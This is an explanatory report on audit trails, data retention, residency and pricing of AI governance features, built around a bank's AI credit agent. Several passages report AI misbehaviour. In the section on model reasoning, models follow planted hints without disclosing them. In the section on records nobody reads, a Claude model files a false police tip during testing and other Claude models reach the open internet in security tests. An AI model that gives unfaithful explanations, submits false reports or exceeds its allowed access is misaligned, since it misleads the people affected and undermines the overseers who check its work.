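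They also found that none of the agent frameworks in their deployment natively produced a record of each decision that could support a refusal letter. The frameworks' logs were good enough for debugging. But one agent fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third assembled the outcome, so the evidence of what influenced what was in the messages between them, and the team had to build its own system to capture those messages. This was one deployment, so the finding may not hold for every framework on the market. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, similarly complains that current agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently, but that paper's case study also covers only one framework. The safe assumption for a buyer is that an agent framework's logs were designed for its programmers.

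In the reference design that Guda and colleagues published afterwards, each event gets a sequence number within its case. Before the system releases a decision, a program checks the record for missing numbers, an out-of-date policy or an absent approval check, and sends any incomplete case to a person. Guda and colleagues prove that the program passes a case exactly when its record satisfies their rules, provided that every tool call and model call goes through the logging checkpoint. The proof covers only whether the bank can reconstruct the decision, not whether the decision is right.

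### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A bank that has unlawfully refused someone has a motive to edit the record, so an outsider needs a way to detect edits. Most methods rely on a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from any text or file. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same hash. The file fingerprints in the table above are hashes.

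A hash chain links the entries of a log. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and || means "joined end to end", then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Each hash is calculated from its entry and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier entry. In a toy version that can be checked by hand, H multiplies the previous hash by seven, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits, with zero as the starting hash. The four entries are the applicant's credit score, monthly income in dollars, debt payments as a percentage of income, and the staff number of the officer who accepted the refusal. After the complaint, someone lowers the income from 3,900 to 3,250 to make the refusal look more justified.

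| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 380 | 3,250 | 730 |
| 3 | 41 | 701 | 41 | 151 |
| 4 | 212 | 119 | 212 | 269 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 730, but the log still has 380. If the forger replaces the 380 with 730, the third hash no longer matches, because 701 was calculated using 380. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every later hash as well.

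A computer can recalculate the hashes in a moment. The new chain is consistent and ends in 269, so only someone who kept the old final hash, 119, can tell that the log was changed. A hash chain therefore offers little protection against a person who controls the whole log, unless the bank regularly stores its latest hash somewhere that person can't reach.

(The toy function is also far too weak. An income of 2,900 would have given 380 as well, and nobody would have noticed the change. The function that real systems use, SHA-256, has so many possible outputs that no one has publicly produced two inputs with the same hash.)

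### Merkle proofs, write-once storage and outside anchors

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to go through the chain, which includes other people's loans. A Merkle tree avoids this. The bank hashes each of the four entries, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

a = H(H(e₁) || H(e₂))
b = H(H(e₃) || H(e₄))
root = H(a || b)

To show that e₂ belongs to the batch, the bank gives the auditor e₂, H(e₁) and b. The auditor hashes e₂, combines the result with H(e₁) to get a, combines that with b, and compares the final value with the root the bank committed to earlier. The auditor never sees entries 1, 3 or 4. A proof needs seven hashes for a batch of a hundred entries and only twenty for a million. The proof shows that e₂ was in the batch in exactly this form, but not that the batch contained everything that happened.

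Write-once storage blocks changes instead of revealing them. It prevents a file from being altered or deleted until a set date, which protects against employees or intruders who want to change or erase entries. It does not protect against entries that were false when recorded or were never recorded.

With outside anchoring, the bank periodically records its latest root outside its own systems, for example with its auditor or a commercial timestamping service, or in a public log or blockchain. The anchor proves that the batch existed in that form by that time. It also exposes a deception that the other methods miss, in which a bank could keep two versions of its history, each with a valid chain, and show a regulator whichever is more convenient. But the anchor doesn't preserve the entries, so if the bank loses the underlying data, it can prove only that a log once existed.

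Bindschaedler and colleagues tested most of these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Plain logs showed no sign of the tampering. A hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the last entry, because in their design each entry stores the hash of the one before it and no later entry exists to check the last. Merkle batches detected changes to the last entry as well. Neither the chain nor the batches detected a forked history in any trial, and only anchoring did.

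The layers add little processing time, storage or expense. A plain log entry took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, while the full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and signed the anchor, but that is still far less time than a credit bureau takes to answer a request. At the fees assumed in the paper, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of a hundred cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the example bank's agent handles 200 applications a day with thirty recorded steps each, it produces about 1.5 million events in a working year. Anchoring them on the cheaper network would cost around $35, and the records would fit in less than a gigabyte, not counting the documents.

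Most of the measurements come from artificial workloads, and a check on real use covered five runs of a coding agent that contained only 38 events. Still, the margin is so wide that it would hardly matter if a production system were several times slower.

Most banks probably don't need a public blockchain. According to the prototype's own paper, a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and a timestamping service may be simpler where both sides have agreed on an auditor. A bank and its supervisor are in roughly that position. A public chain is more useful when dealings between two companies' agents go wrong and the companies never agreed on whose records to trust.

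The prototype's structured log fields may be more valuable day to day than its more prominent features. The researchers planted a failure in a log and searched for the safety check that had evaluated it. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the structured fields returned only the correct one. The comparison favours the prototype, because the researchers wrote the searches and a commercial log system would beat a plain text search. Still, finding one event in a large log is a common problem.

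### What Anthropic's Compliance API records

The example bank has to start from whatever its AI vendor exports. Anthropic's *Compliance API*, the documentation for the export described earlier, prints a sample record of an employee opening a new chat. It contains:

- an identifier for the event, and the time to the second
- two identifiers for the organisation
- the type of actor, with the user's email address and user number
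- the user's network address and browser details
- the type of event, here the creation of a chat
- identifiers for the chat and for the project it belongs to

The record contains nothing that the employee or the model wrote. To read the conversation, the bank makes another request using the chat's identifier. It can fetch uploaded files and projects the same way. Separate requests return session transcripts from Anthropic's other products, including its coding agent Claude Code, its browser extension and its add-ins for office software.

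Compliance staff can also use the API to delete chats and files. This is useful when an employee has pasted in something the bank shouldn't hold, but it means the same tool can both collect and destroy evidence. Access keys have separate permissions, and a careful bank would not give the delete permission to the people whose work the trail is meant to check.

Anthropic sells several other features that overlap with this one, and a buyer could easily confuse them.

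| Feature | When the bank gets the data | What it contains | Can it stop a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log export | When an owner downloads a spreadsheet file | Organisation events over a limited past period, without chats or files | No |
| Compliance API | When the bank's software asks for it | Events, and for Enterprise customers chats, files and session transcripts | No |
| OpenTelemetry stream | As the activity happens | Events from Cowork and Claude Code with usage, cost and machine details; can include prompts and responses | No |
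| Inference hooks | Before the model sees the prompt | Each prompt that the bank's policy covers | Yes |

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending monitoring data, so the bank can send the stream to software it already runs, but Anthropic recommends the Compliance API for retrieving the content of sessions. An inference hook sends the prompt to a security server that the bank controls, and the server can block the prompt. Of these features, only the hook could stop an employee from sending a customer's medical details to the model, while the others would let the bank find out afterwards.

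The Compliance API covers the bank's assistant well but is much less useful for its credit agent. It provides content only from Anthropic's Enterprise products, and the credit agent is the bank's own software, which calls the model directly. A company with only a developer account can retrieve the feed of events but no content. If the bank's vendor were Anthropic, the bank would therefore have to record the credit agent's prompts and answers itself, and the credit agent is the system most likely to end up in court.

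All requests from one customer also share a limit of 600 a minute. If the bank's 5,000 employees each start ten chats a day and each chat takes one request, collecting a day's chats takes at least 83 minutes. That is fine for an overnight job but would hamper a bank that wanted to review every chat as it happened.

OpenAI also lets business customers retrieve both conversations and events. Microsoft's audit entries for Copilot list the files it opened but not the text of the prompt or the answer. Microsoft stores that text in the employee's mailbox, and investigators retrieve it with a separate search tool. A firm that uses all three assistants has to convert three record formats into one before it can search across them.

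### Actions that never reach the log

Tamper-proofing protects only what the log contains. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal because their recorder can't capture actions that bypass it. Kainan and Hershman likewise note that a valid signature shows that a known party produced the record, but not that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

Audit logs miss what employees do in personal chatbot accounts, and they can miss activity in approved products too. Anthropic captures sessions on an employee's computer only while the employee is signed in with the company account. Vendors release new products quickly, and their logs don't always cover a new product from the first day. Coverage can also depend on the subscription, the device and settings such as zero data retention. A buyer can learn more by using each product for an hour and then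 checking the log for the entries than by reading a feature list.

In home-built agents, the usual gap in the audit trail is a tool that an engineer connected directly to save time. Guda and colleagues call this bypass the dominant practical failure in their design, and their proof no longer holds once it happens. Sequence numbers don't reveal the missing events, because events that never reach the log are never numbered.

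The bank can look for such gaps by comparing its log with a record kept by another company. Its credit bureau, for example, bills the bank for every file it pulls. If the March invoice lists 4,100 files and the agent's log contains 3,950, 150 requests were not logged. This check needs no cryptography, and the bank's accountants already have the invoice.

### Handovers between agents

When one agent hands part of a task to another, it often becomes unclear who did what. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe up to five parties behind a single action: the person who asked, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, a helper agent and the tool. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable through this chain to a person, and that few documented systems achieve this reliably.

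Shared credentials are a common reason an audit trail can't show which agent acted. Guda and colleagues found that their agents ran under broad service accounts, which are logins for software, because the institution's access system was designed for human employees with job descriptions. If a main agent and three helpers share one account, a credit bureau's log shows the same name for all four. The auditors objected to the accounts even though no agent had misused one, because nobody could justify such broad permissions.

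In the Ohio case, a helper agent might summarise the bank statements and leave out the sentence explaining that the applicant is a teacher paid over ten months. The main agent would then see two months without income and recommend refusal. A log of the main agent's work alone would look reasonable. A reviewer could find the error only by comparing the helper's summary with the statements, so the bank would need to have recorded both.

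If the helper belongs to another company, each company has half of the trail. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the companies exchange signed references to their log entries and a few harmless details, such as the model version, but keep the contents private. An auditor could then confirm that the two halves match. The companies would have to agree to this before a dispute, when neither has much reason to think about it.

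### Actions without reasons

An audit trail can show that the agent read the bank statements at 09:14:06 and recommended refusal at 09:14:32, but not that the statements caused the refusal. Ojewale and colleagues say that their own design establishes the order of events and leaves people to judge cause and responsibility. In their mortgage example, the bank still has to interview staff to understand why the customer got bad advice.

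An obvious remedy is to record the model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. Researchers disagree on whether to do so. Kainan and Hershman include it in their session logs. Yu also wants the trail to record why an agent acted as well as what it did. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because reasoning text varies between vendors and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and the vendor's contract may forbid customers to log it.

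A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, because the model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by producing words that fit the context. Researchers have tested this by planting a hint in a question, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer is always option A. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it in their explanations.

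This could make the bank's refusal letter wrong. The agent gave irregular income as the reason, but it may have been reacting mostly to the low score, or to something it shouldn't have considered, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. The record proves that the agent gave this explanation, but the bank would be unwise to treat it as proof of why the agent refused the application.

A better test is to run the case again with something changed. The bank can give the agent the same file but with a steady income, and see whether it still recommends refusal. It should repeat this perhaps twenty times, because the answers vary. If the recommendation hardly changes, income was probably not the reason. The test requires the exact prompt, documents and tool results, which is the best reason to store them in full. It also requires the same model, which the vendor may have retired by the time the complaint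 arrives. The scoring model is easier to check, because the bank controls it and can usually calculate how much each factor contributed.

Until such tests are routine, it is safest for the loan officer to write down the reasons for the refusal. The officer's account may also be flawed, but the officer can answer questions about it.

### Personal data in the logs

An audit trail detailed enough to replay a loan decision contains the applicant's bank statements, address, employer and credit history. After a few years, the log is one of the most sensitive databases in the bank, and more people may have access to it than to the loan files, because engineers use logs to fix faults.

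Logging hashes in place of content can reduce the risk. The demonstration software released by Ojewale and colleagues stores a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. An investigator who finds the original elsewhere can check that it matches the hash. But someone has to keep the original, and hashing protects short or predictable data poorly. For example, there are at most a billion possible Social Security numbers, so an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match.

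Guda and colleagues' system extracted only the fields it needed from each document and replaced names and other identifying details with tokens before sending anything to the model. The vendor's logs therefore contained little sensitive data. But the agent couldn't handle cases that depended on information outside those fields, so those went to human reviewers.

A good audit trail is designed to prevent deletion, but European law may require it once the retention period ends. The usual compromise is to encrypt each entry's content, keep only hashes in the permanent chain, and destroy the encryption key when the content must be deleted. This makes the content unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The Agent Flight Recorder derives each entry's key from a master key for the whole batch, so deleting an entry's key is ineffective while the master key exists, because anyone who has the master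 key can derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does depends on the jurisdiction and on how much the remaining details, such as times and tool names, reveal about a person.

### Records nobody reads

On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the form was one of them. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then searched the website's records and found the tip, which had been there for 81 days and was marked as spam.

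Because the tip was labelled as spam, no detective wasted time on it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases Anthropic found as minimal. But the police had a complete record of the tip from the day it arrived, and the record did not alert them. The 81 days include any time Anthropic spent investigating and notifying the police after it noticed the tip, so the tip may have gone unnoticed by Anthropic for less time.

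A larger log makes this worse. After separate incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A person who spent one minute on each would need about 4,000 working years. Only software can read logs on that scale, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should look for, and nobody is likely to have written a rule for false murder tips.

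A bank has much smaller logs and a better idea of what could go wrong, so it can set alerts for events that should never happen, such as a refusal letter without an officer's approval. For everything else, people have to read a sample of the logs. Guda and colleagues learned this when their agents kept applying an old policy that required extra identity checks for customers who no longer needed them. The agents were otherwise working normally, so the monitoring software raised no alarm, and internal auditors found the mistake.

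The example bank could do something similar at modest cost. Each month, a reviewer who had no part in the lending could rebuild twenty refused applications from their case numbers and compare each refusal letter with the evidence. If the reviewer can't rebuild a case, the bank has found a gap in its trail before an examiner or a plaintiff's lawyer does.

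## Controls over where data is stored and who can read it

The example bank keeps a detailed record of every loan its agent handles, and it would like its AI vendor to keep none. Regulated buyers often ask for both. The two requests are mostly compatible because they concern custody, meaning who holds the copy, who can read it, and whom a court can order to hand it over.

A bank that keeps prompts as evidence in its own archive can find them, lock them down and delete them on schedule. The vendor's staff may be able to read any copies on the vendor's servers, and a court can order the vendor to keep those copies for a lawsuit that doesn't involve the bank, as happened to many of OpenAI's customers in 2025. Vendors sell several controls over storage and access, but most of them cover less than their names suggest.

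### Training promises and the 30-day log

The promise that vendors advertise most is not to train their models on customers' data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data from its API, the connection through which a customer's own software calls the model, unless the customer opts in. Its business versions of ChatGPT have the same default. But a vendor can store a customer's prompts or let an employee read them without breaking that promise.

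By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days in an abuse-monitoring log, which it uses to find customers who break its rules. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Separately, some features need to store data to work, such as files that a customer uploads to use again. OpenAI calls this data "application state".

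Customers who want OpenAI to store less of their data can apply for one of two settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse log, with rare exceptions for images and files, but leaves every feature working, including those that store data. Zero data retention keeps the same content out of the log and also stops OpenAI's main text endpoints (the addresses to which software sends each kind of request) from saving responses. OpenAI must approve the customer for either setting, and the customer must then ensure that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

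### What zero retention switches off

OpenAI's documentation lists 28 endpoints, 15 of which are ineligible for zero retention. The table shows the ineligible endpoints that matter most to a business, along with the obvious substitutes.

| Function | How long OpenAI stores the data by default | Eligible for zero retention? | What a zero-retention customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Yes | Resend the earlier conversation with each request |
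| Stored conversations | Until deleted | No | Keep the history itself |
| Uploaded files | Until deleted | No | Include the document in the request |
| Searchable document collections | Until deleted | No | Run its own search index |
| Batches of requests for later processing | Until deleted | No | Send the requests one at a time |
| Agents hosted by OpenAI | Until deleted | No | Run the agent on its own machines |
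| Custom-trained models | Until deleted | No | Do without, or accept the storage |

Most of these functions need stored data, and under zero retention the customer has to store it. A large bank can do that, but a small insurer with two engineers may pay for an AI service and still have to build much of it.

Zero retention also doesn't reliably block the ineligible functions. If an engineer at the bank uploads a file to OpenAI's file store, OpenAI may keep it even though the bank has switched on zero retention. Anthropic excludes much the same functions from zero retention, including files, batches and hosted agents, and tells customers not to rely on its API to block them. The bank therefore needs its own software to block those requests.

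Even the eligible endpoints retain some data. OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours, so that it doesn't have to repeat them, and it keeps generated audio for an hour. If its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for human review. Anthropic may keep prompts and responses for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, and it has also kept the results of its safety checks. In 2026, both companies attached further retention conditions to some models.

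### Storage in one region, processing in another

OpenAI sells regional data storage and regional processing separately. It offers storage in ten regions but runs its models locally in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Canadian insurer can have OpenAI store its chats in Canada, but the model that answers them may run elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced European storage for ChatGPT Enterprise in February 2025, but OpenAI did not add the option of running the model there until January 2026. For those eleven months, a European bank could store its chats in Europe, but they may have been processed elsewhere.

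Local processing has gaps too. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits the promise of local processing to the specialised chips that run the model. Ordinary processors outside the region may still extract the text from an uploaded PDF or Word file, so the contents of a customer's letter can leave Europe even when the model runs there. The promise also excludes logins, billing details, workspace names and anything an employee sends to a web search provider or a connected third-party app, which follows that company's own rules.

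ChatGPT Business, the cheaper plan for smaller firms, offers much less control over where data is stored. According to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, if a customer chooses a region outside the United States, OpenAI still keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for a limited time to monitor for safety and abuse. A small law firm in Dublin could easily miss this, because the plan lets it choose Europe at checkout. On the API, OpenAI requires customers outside the United States to have approved abuse-monitoring controls before they can use data residency, presumably to avoid the same problem.

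Anthropic has fewer regions of its own. According to its *Data residency*, customers that buy directly can store data only in the United States, but can choose between processing there, at a higher price, and processing anywhere. For storage and processing in Europe, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* directs customers to Amazon's and Google's clouds. The cloud company then usually handles the data instead of Anthropic, so customers have to check a different set of retention rules. Each response from Anthropic's own API includes where the model ran, which customers can save in their logs for auditors.

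The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, allows American authorities with a valid legal order to require an American company to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Storing data in Europe may satisfy a bank's contracts or internal policy, but American authorities can still use such an order to get the data from an American vendor that controls it.

### Customer-managed keys

Customer-managed keys give the customer a way to cut off access to data that the vendor already holds. At OpenAI, they work like this:

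1. OpenAI creates a data key and encrypts the customer's content with it.
2. It asks the customer's key service, which runs in the customer's Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, to encrypt the data key with a master key. The master key stays outside OpenAI's systems.
3. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the content.
4. To open the content later, OpenAI has to ask the key service to decrypt the data key.

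If the customer withdraws permission, the last step fails and the stored content becomes unreadable. But OpenAI needs the plain text while its model works on a request, so the keys protect only stored chats. Some features also stop working, including apps that continuously copy in data from other systems and any feature still in testing.

The key service also gives the bank a record of when the vendor used the key, and this second use may matter more to an auditor. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key, so the vendor doesn't control the record.

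Careless key management can make evidence unreadable. Rotating a key creates new key material and leaves old data readable, but switching to a different master key makes the older data inaccessible, which OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* treats as revocation. An administrator who confused the two during a lawsuit could lock a bank out of chats it was legally required to preserve, and would then have to convince the court that this was accidental.

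### The contract for US health data

A hospital covered by HIPAA generally can't give patient data to an AI vendor until the vendor signs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the vendor to protect the data and report breaches. The agreement can allow the vendor to store the data. Anthropic, for example, offers its HIPAA arrangement as an alternative to zero retention. It may keep the data, but with encryption, access controls and audit logging.

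Zero retention and HIPAA agreements cover different features. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages can run under zero retention, but the HIPAA agreement doesn't cover it. An organisation on the HIPAA arrangement gets an error if it tries to use the tool. One that has only zero retention gets no error, so a hospital could send patient data through an uncovered feature and assume this was allowed because the request succeeded. OpenAI's agreement excludes live web search but can cover searches of stored pages, provided the hospital also has zero retention.

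Some of the limits are easy to break by accident. When a hospital asks Claude to fill in a form, Anthropic stores the form's layout separately, without the protections it gives to prompts. The hospital may therefore call a field "diagnosis" but not "Mrs Alvarez's diagnosis", because that name identifies a patient.

### The preservation order in the *New York Times* case

Stored prompts are a legal liability even for a customer that has done nothing wrong, because someone else may sue the vendor. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI, and other publishers joined in. The publishers wanted to know whether people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and argued that those who did were more likely to delete their chats.

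On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). She had refused to make such an order in January.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the reasoning made no sense for its API, whose customers can't delete individual log entries, and that businesses had trusted the company with trade secrets and privileged material. District Judge Sidney Stein was not persuaded and left the order in place on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

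OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or API customers with zero retention. If a bank had run its credit agent on an ordinary API account that summer, OpenAI would have held applicants' financial details well past the usual 30 days. OpenAI's retention terms allowed this because they made an exception for legal duties.

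Judge Wang made clear at a hearing that the preservation order excluded enterprise customers, and OpenAI had no data to preserve from customers with zero retention. Zero retention is the stronger protection, because another judge could easily include enterprise accounts. The outcome does not settle whether a court could order a vendor to start storing data it has never kept.

OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides had negotiated. OpenAI agreed to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also still had to save new data from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had named. Lightcap said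 that only a small, audited legal and security team could reach the saved data.

OpenAI then lost a separate dispute over chats it had stored in the ordinary way. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring it to give the publishers 20 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations it held, with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court found chats relevant even if they had no connection to the publishers' articles, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence. A protective order restricts how the publishers can use the chats. Still, removing names does little to disguise a prompt about an unannounced merger, so companies have good reason to keep employees off personal accounts.

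In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In early November they were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Settings for the example bank

Zero retention is a poor fit for the bank's general assistant, because employees expect to find last week's chats and uploaded files, which have to be stored somewhere. The bank may not be able to get it anyway. Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention on its Team and Enterprise chat products, apart from a separate arrangement for its coding tool.

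An enterprise plan with customer-managed keys and a fixed deletion period would suit the assistant better. ChatGPT Enterprise keeps chats indefinitely by default, but the customer can set a limit of 90 days or more. The bank should copy the chats into its own archive every day, because employees may delete some before the limit. It should also leave third-party apps switched off until someone has read their terms.

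The deletion period may not apply to all the data a vendor holds. Anthropic keeps its feed of user activity for six years, far longer than the default periods at OpenAI and Microsoft. It also keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for six years unless a bank sets a shorter period. A bank that wants its vendor to hold very little data would have to ask about both.

The credit agent can use zero retention because each request can contain everything the model needs. The bank would run the agent and its document search on its own machines and block the endpoints that store data. For European borrowers, it would set up a separate project that stores and processes data in Europe. It would also extract the text from their bank statements itself before sending it. Customer-managed keys would add little, since the vendor would have almost nothing to encrypt. If the bank later wanted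 to recheck thousands of old loans in overnight batches, it could use Modified Abuse Monitoring for that project and delete the batch files afterwards.

With zero retention, the bank holds the only full copy of what the agent sent and received. Its audit trail therefore has to include the full prompts and responses. It should also record where the model ran, if the vendor reports this, and the retention and residency settings in force at the time.

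The agent should save this record before it shows the loan officer a recommendation, and stop if the save fails, because the vendor can't supply a replacement later. At a megabyte of text per application, a year's records would fill only about 50 gigabytes.

When only the bank holds the records, there is also no outsider who can contradict it if it loses or rewrites one. Zero retention doesn't apply to the vendor's usage and billing figures, so the bank can still check its log against those, as it does against the credit bureau's invoice. But the vendor can't help detect edits to the content, which gives the bank more reason to store its hashes with an outsider.

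## How vendors charge for governance features

Vendors price governance features in four ways: they reserve a feature for a higher plan, add a percentage surcharge, sell a separate licence for each user, or include the feature at no charge. Among the settings that suit the example bank, the enterprise plan for its assistant has a fee for every employee, and processing European loans in Europe adds a percentage to the bill for those loans. OpenAI publishes no price for zero retention.

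| Method | Example | US list price, December 2026 | Monthly cost for the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher plan | Claude Enterprise | $20 a user, plus all usage | $100,000 for 5,000 users, plus usage |
| Higher plan | ChatGPT Enterprise | Not published | Negotiated |
| Surcharge | Regional processing at OpenAI or Anthropic | 10% of usage charges | $20,000 on $200,000 of usage |
| Separate licence | Microsoft Agent 365 | $15 a user | $75,000 for 5,000 users |
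| Bundle that includes that licence | Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 a user | $495,000, with office software and Copilot |
| No charge | Amazon's audit log for Anthropic's platform | Nothing extra | $0 |

A bank of this size would negotiate, so it would probably pay less than most of these figures.

### Features reserved for a higher plan

Anthropic's plan for smaller organisations costs $20 per user per month on an annual contract or $25 month to month, according to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*. Premium seats, which allow more usage, cost $100 or $125 on the same terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* lists the same four prices.

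Neither plan includes the exportable record of employees' activity that a regulated firm would want. Anthropic reserves audit logs, the Compliance API, custom retention periods and its HIPAA arrangement for Enterprise customers. OpenAI describes its compliance platform as being for Enterprise and education customers. It tells Business customers who need zero data retention or a HIPAA contract to negotiate a different plan.

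The price of upgrading is hard to work out. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise only through its sales team, and its *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* gives no price for an ordinary seat. Anthropic has let any organisation buy its Enterprise plan online since February, according to its *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users Amid Complaints Its Model Is Getting Worse* reports a seat price of $20, citing a company spokesperson.

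That is also the price of a Team seat on an annual contract, but the audit log is not free, because a Team seat includes a usage allowance and an Enterprise seat does not. Anthropic bills all Enterprise usage separately, at the rates it charges software developers, according to its *What is the Enterprise plan?* Those rates are per token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

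The difference is small for a light user. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card dated 31 August, lists the mid-range model Sonnet 5 at $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it writes. An employee who asks twenty questions every working day, each with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out, uses about $3.80 worth of tokens a month. With that usage included, the Enterprise seat costs roughly $24 a month, against $20 for Team. A programmer who runs coding agents all day might use several hundred dollars' worth of tokens a month.

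The price gap between the two plans reflects more than the audit log. Anthropic's comparison lists ten features that Enterprise has and Team lacks, including automatic creation and removal of staff accounts and the hooks that can block a prompt. Team has its own advantages, such as the usage allowance and up to $500 a month in credits for developers. Team is also limited to 150 seats, so larger customers such as the example bank would have to buy Enterprise even if they never used the audit log.

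The price gap can also change while the audit log stays the same, as Anthropic's Enterprise plan shows. Anthropic used to sell the plan for a flat fee of up to $200 a user, with usage included, and began moving to its present pricing model in November 2025. A software licensing consultant quoted by Gizmodo said the switch could triple the bill for some customers.

In December 2025 OpenAI also expanded the log export that its enterprise customers already had, adding records of logins, administrators' actions and use of its coding tool, Codex. Plan prices from before and after that date therefore cover different sets of logs.

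### Why a cheap feature can carry a high price

Vendors often leave logs out of their cheaper plans, and versioning explains this better than cost alone, because a record of who opened which file costs very little to store. Versioning is economists' term for selling two versions of a product so that customers who can afford more will choose the expensive one. The company doesn't have to know who those customers are, as long as the expensive version has a feature that they must have and that everyone else will happily do without.

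The cheaper version of a product sometimes costs more to make. In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that was nearly identical to its standard model but printed at half the speed, because IBM had added instructions that made it pause.

Audit logs suit versioning very well. Suppose a vendor could sell to design agencies with 1,000 users in total, which would pay $20 per user with or without a log, and to banks with another 1,000 users, which would pay $60 per user but can't buy without a log. Suppose also that either version costs almost nothing to supply.

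| What the vendor sells | Who buys | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One plan with a log, at $20 | Agencies and banks | $40,000 |
| One plan with a log, at $60 | Banks only | $60,000 |
| A plan without a log at $20 and one with a log at $60 | Agencies and banks | $80,000 |

The vendor earns the most by offering two plans. The $40 price difference between them comes from what banks can pay, and the cost of the audit log explains almost none of it.

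A rule that forced the vendor to include a log in every plan wouldn't necessarily save the banks money. The vendor would earn more from a single plan at $60 than from one at $20, so the banks would pay the same as before and the agencies wouldn't buy. If there were 3,000 agency users, a single plan would bring in $80,000 at $20 but only $60,000 at $60, so the vendor would charge everyone $20 and the banks would save $40 a user.

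Audit logs are a crude way to sort customers by what they can pay, because a small clinic has much the same duties as a large hospital but a far smaller budget. Anthropic sells at least 20 Enterprise seats at a time, so a medical practice with twelve staff that wants the HIPAA arrangement has to buy eight seats it doesn't need, for an extra $160 a month in total. Versioning, or selling different sets of features at different prices, also depends on competitors doing much the same. A rival could include the log in its $20 plan and take the small regulated customers, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept it out of theirs.

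### A percentage surcharge for location

OpenAI charges 10% more for requests through its data-residency endpoints, for eligible models released on or after 5 March 2026. Anthropic also charges 10% more than its standard rate to process requests only in the United States, on Claude 4.6 and later models. Its increase applies to every category of token, including the discounted ones for text that the system has recently processed and stored, so the percentage is the same however a customer uses the model.

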